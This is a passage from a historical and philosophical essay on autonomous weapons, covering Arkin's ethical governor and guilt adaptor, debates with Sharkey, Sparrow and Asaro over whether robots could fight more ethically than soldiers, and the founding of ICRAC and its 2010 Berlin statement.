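- θ<sub>i</sub> is a threshold that someone sets for robot i before the mission.
- β<sub>jk</sub> is the amount of harm of type k.
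- σ<sub>k</sub> is the weight given to that type of harm.
- τ is an extra amount that comes from the operator's input.

The prototype used four types of harm:

| Type of harm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite |
| Civilian casualties | 1 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what military necessity allows | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what military necessity allows | 25 |

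Arkin and colleagues worked through an example in their later paper. A robot helicopter carrying GBU bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun patrols between two kill zones on a mission of medium importance. It bombs an enemy unit, predicting no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground troops then find two dead civilians, and the robot detects that a nearby building is badly damaged. Both predictions were wrong by one level, "low" instead of "none", so each of the last two rows of the table counts once. No friendly soldier was hurt, and the example leaves out θ and τ:

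0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

Each class of weapon has its own guilt threshold, and the most destructive weapons have the lowest. The new total exceeds the threshold for the bombs, so the adaptor switches them off. In the second kill zone the robot has to use a Hellfire, and again more civilians die than it predicted. The total reaches the maximum of 100 and the adaptor switches off every weapon, though the helicopter can still fly reconnaissance.

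The two deaths contributed only 1.5 of the 57.75 points, and the rest came from the failed predictions. Arkin and colleagues intended guilt to arise only from unintended effects, so the value measures how far the damage exceeded the forecast. If the governor predicts that a bomb will kill the people in a taxi, and it does, the value does not rise. This makes sense for a safety device, because a robot that predicts damage badly cannot judge proportionality either. But soldiers can feel guilty about deaths they foresaw, so the value makes less sense as a model of guilt.

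The weights also rank friendly lives disturbingly far above civilian ones. One friendly casualty disarms the robot completely, while a civilian casualty adds at most one point of guilt unless the total exceeds what the mission's importance allows. The researchers chose these numbers arbitrarily and warned against using them in real missions. But they deliberately made guilt rise more slowly on important missions, where the governor already tolerates the most civilian harm.

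### Why the value only goes up

The guilt value cannot fall during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor. The rule at the maximum is:

IF V<sub>guilt</sub> > Max<sub>guilt</sub> THEN P<sub>l-ethical</sub> = ø

V<sub>guilt</sub> is the robot's current guilt total, and P<sub>l-ethical</sub> is the set of lethal actions that count as ethical. Once the total passes the maximum, that set is empty and the robot may not fire at anything until people have reviewed the mission. Arkin and colleagues wanted inaccurate predictions to make the robot less destructive, never more. If the total faded with time, the helicopter could use its bombs again after an hour without incident, even if nobody had found out why its prediction was wrong.

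The review after the mission was supposed to find the cause of the error, and could add new prohibitions for future missions. The team had designed this review but not implemented it, so the prototype could disarm a robot without correcting what had gone wrong. Switching to smaller weapons helps if the blast was larger than expected, but much less if the robot mistook civilians for soldiers. The adaptor also depends on someone finding the dead, as the ground troops did in the example, and in remote areas there may be nobody to look.

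### Guilt without feeling

Arkin considered remorse, compassion and shame before choosing guilt, according to a press account reproduced in Moral Machines' *guilty robots make it into nyt* (2009). Unlike shame, which is a judgement of the whole person, guilt is a judgement of a particular act, and psychologists have found that it leads people to change their behaviour constructively. The public was divided about the idea. In the survey for the Army project, 49 per cent of respondents thought guilt would be beneficial in a military robot, 59 per cent said the same of sympathy, and 75 per cent opposed anger.

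The adaptor's guilt variable is not guilt in the human sense. People who feel guilty believe they have done wrong, think worse of themselves and want to make amends, and the model by Smits and De Boeck included all of this. The adaptor has only a running total and a set of cut-offs. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged the difference in a footnote, writing that the word guilt "by no means" implied that the robot felt anything, and meant only that the variable could change its overt behaviour.

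The adaptor, like a fuse, can work without feeling anything. That is enough to defend the mechanism but is a weaker defence of the name. Georgia Tech's *Giving Robots a Humane Touch* (2009) described the adaptor as "modeled on human feelings of guilt", and the press account described "something akin to emotions". A reader who took this literally might conclude that the robot could bear some of the blame for a massacre. Sparrow's test rules that out because the robot cannot suffer. So does Arkin's own argument that responsibility returns to the people who control the machine.

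Arkin knew that artificial emotions can mislead people. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, he hoped to add compassion, empathy and remorse to robots that care for children and elderly people, but acknowledged that such emotions are designed to encourage people to become attached to machines. In war, artificial emotions are most likely to mislead the commanders and politicians who decide whether a robot with a "conscience" is safe to use.

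## 2008–2012: Could robots fight more ethically than soldiers?

The software from Arkin's laboratory would be worth installing only if robots using it treated people better than the soldiers they replaced. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin argued that one day they would. Some of his opponents thought this was technically impossible. Others held that letting machines choose whom to kill would be wrong even if Arkin was right.

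### Better than soldiers, but not perfect

Arkin was convinced that future robots could behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers can in similar circumstances, though he did not expect them to be "perfectly ethical". He defined ethical behaviour mainly as obeying the laws of war. If he was right, armies using such robots could kill fewer civilians and destroy less of their property, ideally without becoming less effective. He listed several "daunting problems", including the need for software that could tell combatants from civilians, and wrote that it was too early to know whether the work would succeed.

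He gave six reasons for his prediction:

- A robot need not protect itself, so it does not have to shoot first when it is unsure of a target.
- Robots will eventually have better sensors than people, such as radar that penetrates walls and instruments that detect sound and ground vibration.
- Designers can leave out fear, anger and frustration, which cloud soldiers' judgement.
- A robot need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress ignore or distort whatever contradicts their beliefs. Arkin thought this had contributed to the loss of an Iranian airliner that the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988.
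- A robot can combine information from many sources faster than a person can before it fires.
- A robot working alongside soldiers could watch how everyone behaved and report violations, and its presence alone might discourage them.

### The Army's survey of troops in Iraq

Arkin's claim depends on how badly soldiers behave as well as how well robots might. His main evidence about soldiers came from *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), an Army medical report. Colonel Carl Castro, chief of military psychiatry at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, led the team. According to *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007), the team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq between August and October 2006. Earlier teams had not examined ethics, but commanders in Iraq asked this one to do so in order to improve training.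 The Pentagon released the findings in May 2007.

Arkin quoted twelve of them, including these:

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
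| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

*Stress linked to battlefield misconduct* (Jelinek, 2007) reported that about 10 per cent of the troops surveyed admitted mistreating noncombatants by needlessly hitting or kicking them or damaging Iraqi property. Seventeen per cent thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents, and more than 40 per cent would allow torture to save a comrade's life.

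These figures are disturbing, but they do not show how often soldiers killed civilians unlawfully or by mistake, which is the rate Arkin's robots would have to beat. The questions about misconduct covered insults, blows, property damage and units that bent or ignored the rules of engagement. Opinions are also weak evidence of conduct. The Army's acting surgeon general, quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, said that troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them and were "not torturing the people". She was right to separate opinions from acts, although some troops had admitted to mistreating civilians in other ways.

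Officials also told reporters that they had chosen the units exposed to the most combat, so the results probably make American forces as a whole look worse than they were. Arkin could reply, though, that these are the units where robots would replace troops.

It is uncertain how many soldiers would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, put the share at 44 per cent, whereas the figure Arkin quoted implies 55 per cent. The difference may come from how unanswered questions were counted.

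### Whether soldiers can improve

Arkin concluded that it was unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the laws of war amid the horror of battle, even with training. A study of a training programme by Warner and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. In the winter of 2007–08, officers in an infantry brigade of about 3,500 soldiers in Iraq showed their subordinates scenes from war films, including a village search in *Platoon*, and discussed the scenes with them. Those subordinates then taught the people below them, until the whole brigade had taken part. Each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes.

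Before the training, 13.6 per cent of 397 soldiers said they had needlessly damaged or destroyed private property. About three months afterwards, 5.0 per cent of 421 soldiers said so. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent. The brigade had no untrained group for comparison, and the soldiers may have learned which answers their officers wanted, so the training may have had less effect than the figures suggest. But if an hour or so of discussion produced even half of this change, soldiers' conduct in 2006 is a poor standard for judging robots that might arrive decades later.

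Arkin's argument about emotions had stronger support. In *Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War*, Wilk, Bliese and colleagues (2013) found that, of several possible influences, aggression had the strongest association with misconduct (coefficient 0.30). Witnessing atrocities (0.14) and fighting (0.13) had weaker associations, and post-traumatic stress disorder had almost none (0.04). A machine without aggression would lack the factor most closely tied to misconduct in that study.

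However, several causes of war crimes that Arkin listed have little to do with a soldier's temper. Unclear orders, an enemy who is hard to identify and pressure from above for a high body count would affect a robot's missions too. Arkin wrote that genocidal thinking and revenge were alien to artificial intelligence and would probably remain so. But leaders who want a massacre do not need a robot to share their motives, because they would control its orders and the rules in its governor. The robot might also obey more reliably than frightened young men would.

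Sharkey and other critics added that soldiers' feelings, particularly sympathy, sometimes prevent killing. Arkin's paper contains some evidence for this, though he used it to show how hard it is to turn people into fighters. He cited S. L. A. Marshall, an American military writer who claimed in 1947 that only 15 per cent of the soldiers interviewed had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 per cent had the chance. Historians have since questioned Marshall's numbers. If they are even partly right, robots would kill in many situations where people hold back. Most of the additional dead would be enemy soldiers who are lawful targets, so this does not contradict Arkin's claim about obeying the law. It does weaken the wider claim that robots would treat people more humanely.

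### Ice cream, umbrellas and wounded men

Sharkey's main objection was that robots could not tell whom they were shooting at. In 2008 he imagined a child in a city at war who points her ice cream at a robot to share it, and the robot shoots her. An enemy could also trick a robot into killing innocent people. He doubted that an "artificial conscience" would help, because the number of possible moral problems among civilians could approach infinity and several events could happen at once.

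Sharkey also rejected a simpler idea in a US Navy document, that machines should target machines and leave people to target people. He replied that a robot could not pinpoint a weapon without pinpointing the person using it, and might not recognise the weapon.

Sparrow reviewed the exchange in 2016 and described the difficulty more fully. A robot would have to tell a rifle from a folded umbrella while moving, from many angles and in poor light. Recognising weapons would not be enough, since in many places men carry them as a matter of honour, peacekeepers carry them too, and children sometimes climb on old tanks in playgrounds. A badly wounded soldier lying alone is not a lawful target, but to a robot he might look just like one waiting in ambush.

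Proportionality would be harder still, because the robot would have to judge how much a target mattered, whether another chance to attack it would come, and whether the army could achieve the same goal less destructively. Sparrow found it difficult to imagine a computer making such judgements without human-level general intelligence.

Arkin's governor could not solve these problems of identification, and Sparrow also thought it treated ethics as a set of clear rules ranked by priority. He argued that ethics is "a realm of meanings". Whether a killing is murder depends on concepts such as intention, legitimacy and justice, and he did not expect a computer to apply these reliably in the foreseeable future. This objection is a stronger reason not to call the governor "ethical" than to reject the device itself.

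Arkin also suggested that a human operator could monitor the robot's reasoning and intervene, and other writers proposed that the robot should ask for help with cases it could not resolve. Sparrow replied that asking for help would give up much of the speed and independence that made autonomous weapons attractive. He also argued that a robot that could not be trusted to answer ethical questions could not be trusted to recognize difficult ones. This second objection is too strong. A bank's fraud software can refer every unusual payment to a clerk without understanding any of them, and a robot could likewise refer every case in which it detected an unidentified person. This precaution would still fail when the robot was confident but wrong, for example if it mistook the ice cream for a pistol.

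### Where discrimination is easier

Sparrow accepted that the critics had overstated their case. Few civilians travel by submarine, and military equipment is fairly easy to distinguish in air combat and in attacks on artillery or air defences. Tanks have distinctive shapes, radar signatures and heat signatures. Existing systems could already make these distinctions reliably, so he rejected the claims that robots would never be able to do so and that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate. Such weapons might even be more reliable than people if an army confined them to a "kill box", a marked area containing few or no civilians.

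Sparrow still saw problems at sea and in the air. A warship whose guns are destroyed and whose whole crew is struggling to keep it afloat no longer threatens anyone, but it may look normal on radar. He considered a "surrender beacon" that forces could switch on to signal that they had given up, which seemed more practical for ships and vehicles than for individual soldiers. It would not protect people too badly hurt to switch it on.

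This concession makes the Navy's idea of machines targeting machines easier to defend. Sharkey was right that an attack on a tank also attacks its crew, but the crew of an enemy tank are normally lawful targets. His objection has much more force in a town where a man with a rifle may be guarding his shop. But Arkin's hope of saving civilians also depends on using robots in towns, because few civilians are present where robots would have the least trouble.

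Image recognition has improved greatly since 2008, and current software would probably identify an ice cream in a clear photograph. The dispute has therefore moved from recognising objects to the harder task of judging people's status and intentions. In 2024, for example, Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that Lavender, software that rated Gaza residents as likely militants, was wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli army denied using software to identify militants and described Lavender as a database. Even if the officers' figure is accurate, it does not settle Arkin's question without an error rate for analysts who did the same work unaided. It also measures errors in choosing people from intelligence data, which is a different task from recognising a fighter on a street.

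### Remote control as the alternative

Arkin compared autonomous robots with soldiers in combat. But an army can also use a remotely controlled weapon, or give its troops the sensors and warning software that a robot would carry. Most of Arkin's six reasons favour these alternatives as well:

| Advantage Arkin claimed | Could a remotely controlled weapon have it? |
|---|---|
| No need to protect itself | Yes, because its crew is far away |
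| Better sensors | Yes, if the radio link can carry the data |
| No fear or anger | Partly, since the crew is safe but can still be angry or tired |
| No scenario fulfilment | Partly, if software warns the crew about evidence they have overlooked |
| Faster use of information | Not if the decision has to be quicker than a person can make it |
| Reporting violations | Yes, and even an unarmed robot with a camera could do it |

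The Vincennes's computers had recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. Software that alerted the captain to the contradiction might have saved the 290 people on the airliner without taking the decision away from him.

Arkin argued against remote control by warning of "numbed killing", in which crews in Nevada bomb people on the other side of the world and can pretend that nobody is dying. He also cited 2010 news reports that blamed a drone crew for the deaths of Afghan civilians. But the officer who launches an autonomous weapon is at least as far from its victims, and may never see them even on a screen. Distance is therefore no reason to prefer autonomy unless the robot's judgement is better than the crew's, which Arkin had to prove.

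That leaves speed and the loss of radio contact, which matter most in air combat, under water or against missiles. Neither is usually a problem in a counterinsurgency campaign, where soldiers live among civilians and have the most opportunities to mistreat them. Arkin's case is therefore strongest when the robot is compared with a frightened soldier in a street, and much weaker when it is compared with an attentive crew that has the same information. But a crew may merely approve what the software recommends. The officers who spoke about Lavender said they often spent only about 20 seconds on a suspect, and a check that brief would add little to the software's judgement.

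### Whether fewer civilian deaths would be enough

Even if a robot killed fewer civilians than soldiers would, Sparrow thought average human conduct was "arguably" the wrong standard. Nobody could excuse deliberately or negligently killing two civilians for every ten enemy fighters by showing that other units usually killed three. We may demand perfect compliance with the rules protecting civilians from soldiers, even though they seldom achieve it, because they can choose not to target civilians. Sending in a robot that nobody could reasonably expect to comply is defensible, he argued, only if the number of civilian deaths is all that matters.

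Sparrow's example concerns deliberate or negligent killing, whereas Arkin also hoped to prevent honest mistakes. The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions, not to avoid every mistake, and what is feasible depends on the alternatives. If a commander must stop an attack on a town and can send either nervous recruits or a robot that has killed half as many bystanders in realistic trials, choosing the robot hardly seems negligent. The case is different if he could have used a remotely controlled weapon that does better than both, or called off an unimportant mission.

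Supporters of autonomous weapons could also appeal to what civilians want. Sparrow discussed Brian Williams, who had argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to the far more destructive operations of the Pakistani army. Sparrow regarded such a preference as coerced, because people told to accept robots or face soldiers have not meaningfully consented, especially if they did nothing to bring about the war. This objection shows that consent cannot justify the attack, but not that an army already justified in attacking should ignore which method the people in danger would prefer.

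### Asaro and the need for human judgement

Peter Asaro, a philosopher and another founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that the laws of war implicitly require human judgement, however accurate a weapon is. To apply the principles of discrimination, proportionality and military necessity, people must consider the situation in front of them and decide whether killing is justified, and they may not hand that decision to a machine as if it were a calculation. He argued similarly from human rights law, which protects life and guarantees due process. He concluded that states and soldiers have a duty never to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has determined, in each case, that such force is morally and legally legitimate.

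If a computer judged guilt more accurately than juries do, many people would still object to its sentencing a defendant to death, because they think he is entitled to have somebody hear and weigh his case. A soldier in battle gets nothing like a trial, however, and the law allows an enemy to kill him solely because he is a combatant. The comparison with a court works better for civilians and people whose status is in doubt, since they have the most to lose if nobody considers their case.

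The text of the law partly supports Asaro. The First Additional Protocol addresses its rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and its drafters surely had people in mind. But the officer who launches an autonomous weapon also plans and decides upon an attack. Whether the law requires more than that depends on how much a single decision may cover. One person may approve a strike on a particular tank, or on every tank in a ten-mile square for the next six hours. Asaro's requirement of a judgement in each case rules out the second kind of approval, but his opponents could say that he added this requirement to the law.

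Three other philosophers, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, made a different argument about moral judgement. They held that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to a set of rules, and that a machine cannot act for the right reasons even when it does the right thing. For these reasons, they argued, autonomous weapons are wrong unless something weightier justifies them. Michael Robillard objected in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* that this treats the weapon as making genuine decisions without being responsible for them, which he considered incoherent. In his view such a weapon is either a genuine agent, with responsibilities and perhaps rights, or a social institution in physical form. If it is an institution, its "decisions" result from many people's choices, and the moral question is whether those people acted for good reasons. On that view, Arkin's programmers and officers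 could have the right reasons even though the robot has none.

### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow drew on Nagel to reach a conclusion similar to Asaro's. If a robot chooses the victim, nobody seems to relate to him as a person, however accurate the robot is. Sparrow then raised a serious objection to his own argument. If the robot is only a tool, the relationship is between the victim and the officer who launched it. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates does not know whom she will kill either, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. Anyone who thinks it is possible to use those weapons and still respect the victim as a person has no obvious reason to deny that the same is possible with robots.

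Sparrow therefore relied on a second argument, about what using such weapons expresses. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt for his humanity. What counts as contempt depends partly on shared customs. Sparrow pointed to an opinion survey that had found strong hostility to robots with permission to kill, and took this as evidence that most people regard such killing as deeply disrespectful. He thought this was enough to support a treaty banning autonomous weapons as evil in themselves. He also thought it answered people who wanted to see the weapons in action before judging them, because he objected to using them at all, whatever their results.

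Defenders of lethal robots had pointed out that a Hellfire missile kills the same way whether a robot, a remote crew or a helicopter pilot fires it. Sparrow replied that an officer who launches a robot does not fire the missile herself. She uses the robot to kill, so it makes sense to ask whether killing that way is disrespectful.

In *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), Jenkins and Purves called the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones "illusory". They thought that if an army is permitted to send ordinary soldiers on a mission, sending autonomous weapons instead is consistent with respect when the army can expect fewer civilian casualties. They did not side entirely with Arkin, since they had also argued, together with Strawser, that autonomous weapons were objectionable for other reasons. Sparrow published a rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?*,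 the same year.

The comparison with corpses is also weaker than it looks, because armies can stop mutilating the dead without harming anyone, but if Arkin's prediction came true, giving up robots would mean that more civilians died. Sparrow was asking what an army owes to the enemy soldiers it attacks, while Arkin was mainly concerned about the people living nearby. A family whose house survives because a robot waited may not care much whether the attack expressed respect for the gunmen next door. Sparrow's argument also relies on custom, and people may get used to robots, as they did to bombing from the air. He admitted that this made the case "much weaker than critics might prefer".

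### Sparing soldiers and regulating gradually

Strawser had earlier defended remotely piloted aircraft in *Moral Predators* (2010), on the principle that a commander may not expose his own troops to lethal risk unless the risk helps to achieve something worthwhile that safer means could not. On this principle, if a pilot in Nevada can do the job as well and as justly as one over Kandahar, the commander has a duty to use the pilot in Nevada. Arkin described some of the harm that combat does to soldiers. He cited a study of the Second World War which found that 98 per cent of surviving troops suffered psychiatric trauma after 60 days of continuous combat, and reported that 115 American soldiers had killed themselves in 2007.

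This duty does not extend easily to autonomous weapons. Remote control already protects the crew, so autonomy spares more soldiers only where a radio link is impossible and the army would otherwise have to send people. The principle also allows the safer means only if using it is just. Strawser later joined Purves and Jenkins in arguing against autonomous weapons.

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, argued against a ban on practical grounds in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012). They expected autonomy to arrive in small steps, as engineers automated navigation, then tracking, then the timing of shots, with no obvious point at which a weapon became forbidden. They also argued that some states would refuse to join a ban or would break it, and that a ban could deny civilians the benefit of more precise weapons. They wanted the United States to set standards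 early, review each weapon under existing law, allow autonomy first where the risks were low, and explain its policy publicly so that other countries might follow it.

Sparrow's concession about submarines and air defences fits this approach well. But gradual regulation works only if somebody can stop the process between steps, and the same government would write the rules, test the weapon and decide whether it had passed, mostly in secret. An army under pressure in a war could easily extend a weapon's use from an empty stretch of sea to a crowded coast.

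In 2008 Sharkey asked only for international discussion and legislation on how, where and when armies could use autonomous robots, but he later campaigned for a ban. Arkin moved partway towards his critics in 2013, when he supported a moratorium on using the weapons until they could meet the requirements of the laws of war. An army would then have to show that a weapon met those requirements before using it. He still opposed a ban because he thought further research might save civilian lives. He and his critics had not agreed how to test whether a robot met the requirements, or which human performance to measure it against.

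## 2009–2010: The founding of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control

Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro, Noel Sharkey and Robert Sparrow worked in different fields and on three continents. They read each other's papers, found that they shared many worries about military plans for armed robots, and arranged to meet in Sheffield in September 2009. One of them joined electronically, as Altmann and colleagues later recalled. The meeting lasted two days, and the four came out of it as founders of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, or ICRAC. (The similar initials ICRC belong to the International Committee of the Red Cross.)

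### What the founders brought

Altmann, a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund, was the only one of the four who had made a career of arms control. In *Uninhabited Systems and Arms Control* (Altmann, 2010), an interview, he said he had done research for disarmament for 25 years. Some of it was on automatic sensors that let former enemies check each other's compliance with agreements. He also assessed new military technologies early, so that states could agree on limits before the weapons spread, an approach known as preventive arms control. This work led him to study very small robots and then nanotechnology, and he had already recommended limits on unmanned vehicles.

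Sharkey knew what sensors and software could and couldn't do. He was also well known in Britain as a judge on the BBC series *Robot Wars*, so journalists called him. "I'm not an expert in ethics and law but I bring technological input," he told Gibson (2010), a freelance journalist.

Asaro was a philosopher of technology who had written his dissertation on early computer models of the brain and made a documentary about robots and emotion. He turned to weapons while working on a paper on robot ethics, because the military was paying for most of the research on machines that might hurt people. He later developed the group's main legal argument, that the laws of war require human judgement.

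Sparrow contributed applied ethics and just war theory. Earlier in 2009 he had published a case for arms control of robotic weapons, which differed from his 2007 paper on responsibility. He wanted to limit the weapons' range, the length of their missions and their destructive power. He feared that governments would start more fights if they could attack from a distance without losing any pilots, and that robots near a rival's border could set off a war by accident. He did not expect robots to kill more people than the weapons they replaced.

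### The mission statement

ICRAC's founders called for an urgent international discussion of "an arms control regime" for military robots. Their *Mission Statement* (2009) listed five matters for governments to consider.

The founders listed a lower threshold for armed conflict as a danger to discuss, but proposed no specific rule to address it. A government that can send machines instead of soldiers may be readier to go to war. This worry belongs to arms control and to jus ad bellum, the morality of starting wars.

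The founders proposed prohibiting the development, deployment and use of armed autonomous systems, and said that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". This is the only proposal that rests mainly on ethics, though the founders' reasons differed. Asaro opposed handing the decision to a machine however accurate it was. Altmann relied more on what machines could not yet do. He thought that the laws of war assume human reasoning, which computers would not match for at least one or two decades. He noted that the organisers of RoboCup, a football tournament for robots, did not expect to beat the human world champions until about the middle of the century. Altmann conceded that if robots one day consistently did better than people, one could argue, much as Arkin did, that the laws and ethics of war would demand replacing soldiers. But he thought that machines of that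 ability might endanger humanity in other ways, and that governments could have good reason to prohibit their development.

The founders wanted ordinary arms-control limits on the range and weapons of remotely controlled, or "man in the loop", systems, and on stationing them in ways that threaten other states. If one state keeps heavily armed drones circling just outside another's airspace, the second state has only minutes to decide whether a drone that turns inland has a fault or is starting an attack. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of exporting states, already restricted sales of unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Altmann pointed out that the group leaves out some of the countries that make such aircraft and does not limit its members' own arsenals.

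The proposal to keep nuclear weapons off unmanned systems also comes from arms control. Altmann warned that using robots as new carriers for nuclear weapons would undermine the treaties that had reduced American and Russian arsenals. Read literally, the proposal might also cover ballistic missiles, since they carry no crew.

The founders wanted to ban robot weapons in space before anyone deployed them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit but doesn't forbid conventional weapons there.

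Arkin's case for ethical robots therefore addresses only one of the five items in the mission statement. Even a perfect ethical governor would not keep a drone patrol from alarming a neighbour, for example. Sparrow's responsibility argument does not appear in the statement.

Four of the five items also apply to weapons with a human at the controls. Sharkey had written in 2008 that such weapons raised only the same ethical questions as an ordinary air strike, but the founders' case for limiting them rested largely on peace and stability. They were also disturbed by how many civilians American and British drones were killing in Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan. Sharkey told Gibson that another reason to limit these weapons was that outsiders would soon be unable to tell them from autonomous ones. He cited two machines capable of autonomy, the experimental British aircraft Taranis and South Korea's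 SGR-A1 sentry robot, and said the public did not know whether a person was in the loop.

### The Berlin workshop

A year later ICRAC held its first large meeting, a workshop in Berlin from 20 to 22 September 2010. The German Foundation for Peace Research and Britain's Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust paid for it. According to the foundation's *Arms Control for Robots* (2010), the organisers invited most of the academics who had written on the ethics, law or security effects of unmanned vehicles, along with some people from military research and planning, the Red Cross, politicians or their staff, and a few campaigners.

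They also invited people who disagreed with them. Wallach and Allen (2010), the machine ethicists who had contributed to the Navy's report, listed Arkin on their blog as one of the participants, and later wrote about their conversations with him in Berlin. In *Robot warfare*, a *Guardian* report, Bowcott (2010) mentioned military advisers and human rights lawyers as well as peace activists. Steve Wright of Leeds Metropolitan University, who was to speak about terrorists getting hold of drones, told Bowcott it was naive to expect the machines to stay in the hands of governments when every arms fair was selling them.

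The participants wrote a statement that went well beyond the one from Sheffield. The founders had asked governments to consider a list of topics, but the Berlin signatories said what a treaty should contain. It should prohibit armed autonomous robots, robotic space weapons, and the arming of "new kinds" of unmanned systems with nuclear weapons, a wording that leaves existing missiles alone. For remotely controlled weapons it should set limits on:

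- range and payload
- endurance, meaning how long a machine can stay out
- the number of each class that a state may field
- how small an armed machine may be.

The limit on size fits Altmann's earlier research on miniature weapons, which would be easy to hide and to smuggle.

The statement also addressed responsibility, which the founders had left out a year before. It required that at least one person be personally and legally responsible for any decision about using force and for its foreseeable results. Sparrow had argued that it could be unfair to blame an officer for a choice that a machine made. The signatories avoided that problem by insisting that a person always make the decision, so that someone could justly answer for it. They applied the rule to injuring people as well as killing them, and to starting a battle or a war.

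The signatories would still let negotiators exempt automatic systems that armies had long used, or that met a compelling need to protect human life from immediate threats. A warship's Phalanx gun would presumably qualify. South Korea could make a similar case for its sentry robots, which guard soldiers against sudden attack, so much would depend on the exemption's wording. The signatories were firmer about robots defending themselves. They rejected the argument that military necessity would require such self-defense, and welcomed the prospect that their rule would make robots less effective against each other.

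Their claim that the rule was "verifiable" is hard to accept. Inspectors can count aircraft and measure their fuel tanks, so limits on numbers and range resemble those in older treaties. But a software change can make a remotely controlled drone autonomous from one day to the next. Sharkey's own remark about Taranis and the sentry robot shows the problem.

### Dissent

Twenty-one people signed the statement, ten of them from Germany, five from the United States and four from Britain. Nearly all were academics or independent experts, and none listed the Red Cross or a government ministry as an affiliation. The workshop adopted the text by majority vote, and ICRAC published it with a note that participants had disagreed about its details and the underlying questions of ethics, policy and political strategy. Some participants could not vote or sign because of the institutions they worked for.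 Others had to leave early, according to Untergrund-Blättle's *Expert Workshop on Limiting Armed Tele-Operated and Autonomous Systems* (2010). The missing signatures therefore do not show how many participants opposed the text.

Arkin did not sign the statement, which called for a ban on further development of the kind of weapon his software was meant for. Wallach and Allen did sign, but they later doubted that a complete ban was practical, because autonomy would be hard for negotiators to define and for inspectors to check. They suggested that the American president first issue an order limiting what the country's own weapons could do.

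### Ridicule and cautious support

The technology website The Register mocked the meeting in *Fruitcake profs demand strict curbs on killer robots*. The article brought up Sharkey's actors' union card, Asaro's film about robots and love, and Sparrow's writing on male pregnancy. It claimed that nobody serious had paid attention to Sharkey's warnings.

He did make one argument worth answering, which was that without drones, armies would probably send manned bombers and kill far more people. The signatories had not asked armies to give up drones, but a treaty limiting drones could have that effect in some wars. Asaro himself had noted that ordinary air strikes and commando raids had killed more civilians in Afghanistan than drones had. Altmann accepted that a drone could in principle allow more precise attacks, since it watches the target and carries the weapon. But he replied that piloted aircraft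 could do this too, and that drone crews had often killed the wrong people. This exchange concerns remotely controlled weapons and has no bearing on the proposed ban on autonomous ones.

In a passage that ICRAC reproduced on its website, the *New York Times* reported that November that an international group including human rights advocates and government officials had called for agreements to limit the weapons. This made the support sound broader than it was, since only a majority of the meeting's participants had backed the text.

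In *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots* (2011), eleven American scholars and lawyers who worked on emerging military technology, including Marchant, Allenby, Arkin, Patrick Lin and a retired brigadier general, responded to the Berlin statement. They noted that not every participant had supported it, but agreed that the issue should be discussed before armies deployed such robots. They took no position on a ban, and considered codes of conduct and other non-binding rules alongside treaties. Arkin and ICRAC thus agreed that governments should talk, but not on what the talks should produce.

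### How a small group made itself heard

ICRAC had no mass membership. Its members wrote papers, gave interviews and spoke to anyone who invited them, including armed forces. In May 2010, for example, Altmann briefed British Pugwash, a group of scientists and others concerned about weapons, on American plans for unmanned vehicles up to 2034. The group's *Armed robots and military nanotechnology* (2010) records the briefing. Altmann said that governments had so far responded very little and that most robotics researchers had not yet taken up the subject.

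Other opponents of drones used different methods. The Fellowship of Reconciliation, a peace organisation in Oxford, had used a freedom of information request to find out how often British drones had opened fire. Two days before the Berlin workshop it held a conference called Drone Wars, where Sharkey also spoke. ICRAC's members could offer technical and legal knowledge, which gave them access to meetings where protesters would not have been welcome. But they could not put much pressure on a government that listened and did nothing.

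The Berlin meeting also led to a special issue of the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, which the founders edited and published in 2013. They wanted its readers to join the debate and printed some views they did not share. Thomas Hellström suggested that it might eventually make sense to punish robots that learn from experience, which Sparrow had denied. Ryan Tonkens argued that anyone who built autonomous robots should program them to be pacifists.

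Several participants in the Berlin workshop joined ICRAC. By then larger organisations, including some that had helped to ban landmines, were taking an interest. They formed a coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, with ICRAC as a founding member.

### A mission fulfilled?

In May 2014, governments held their first multilateral meeting on autonomous weapons, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular arms. Eighty-seven countries attended, and Sharkey and Asaro both spoke. Two days after the meeting ended, Sharkey (2014) announced in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* that ICRAC had achieved the first part of its mission.

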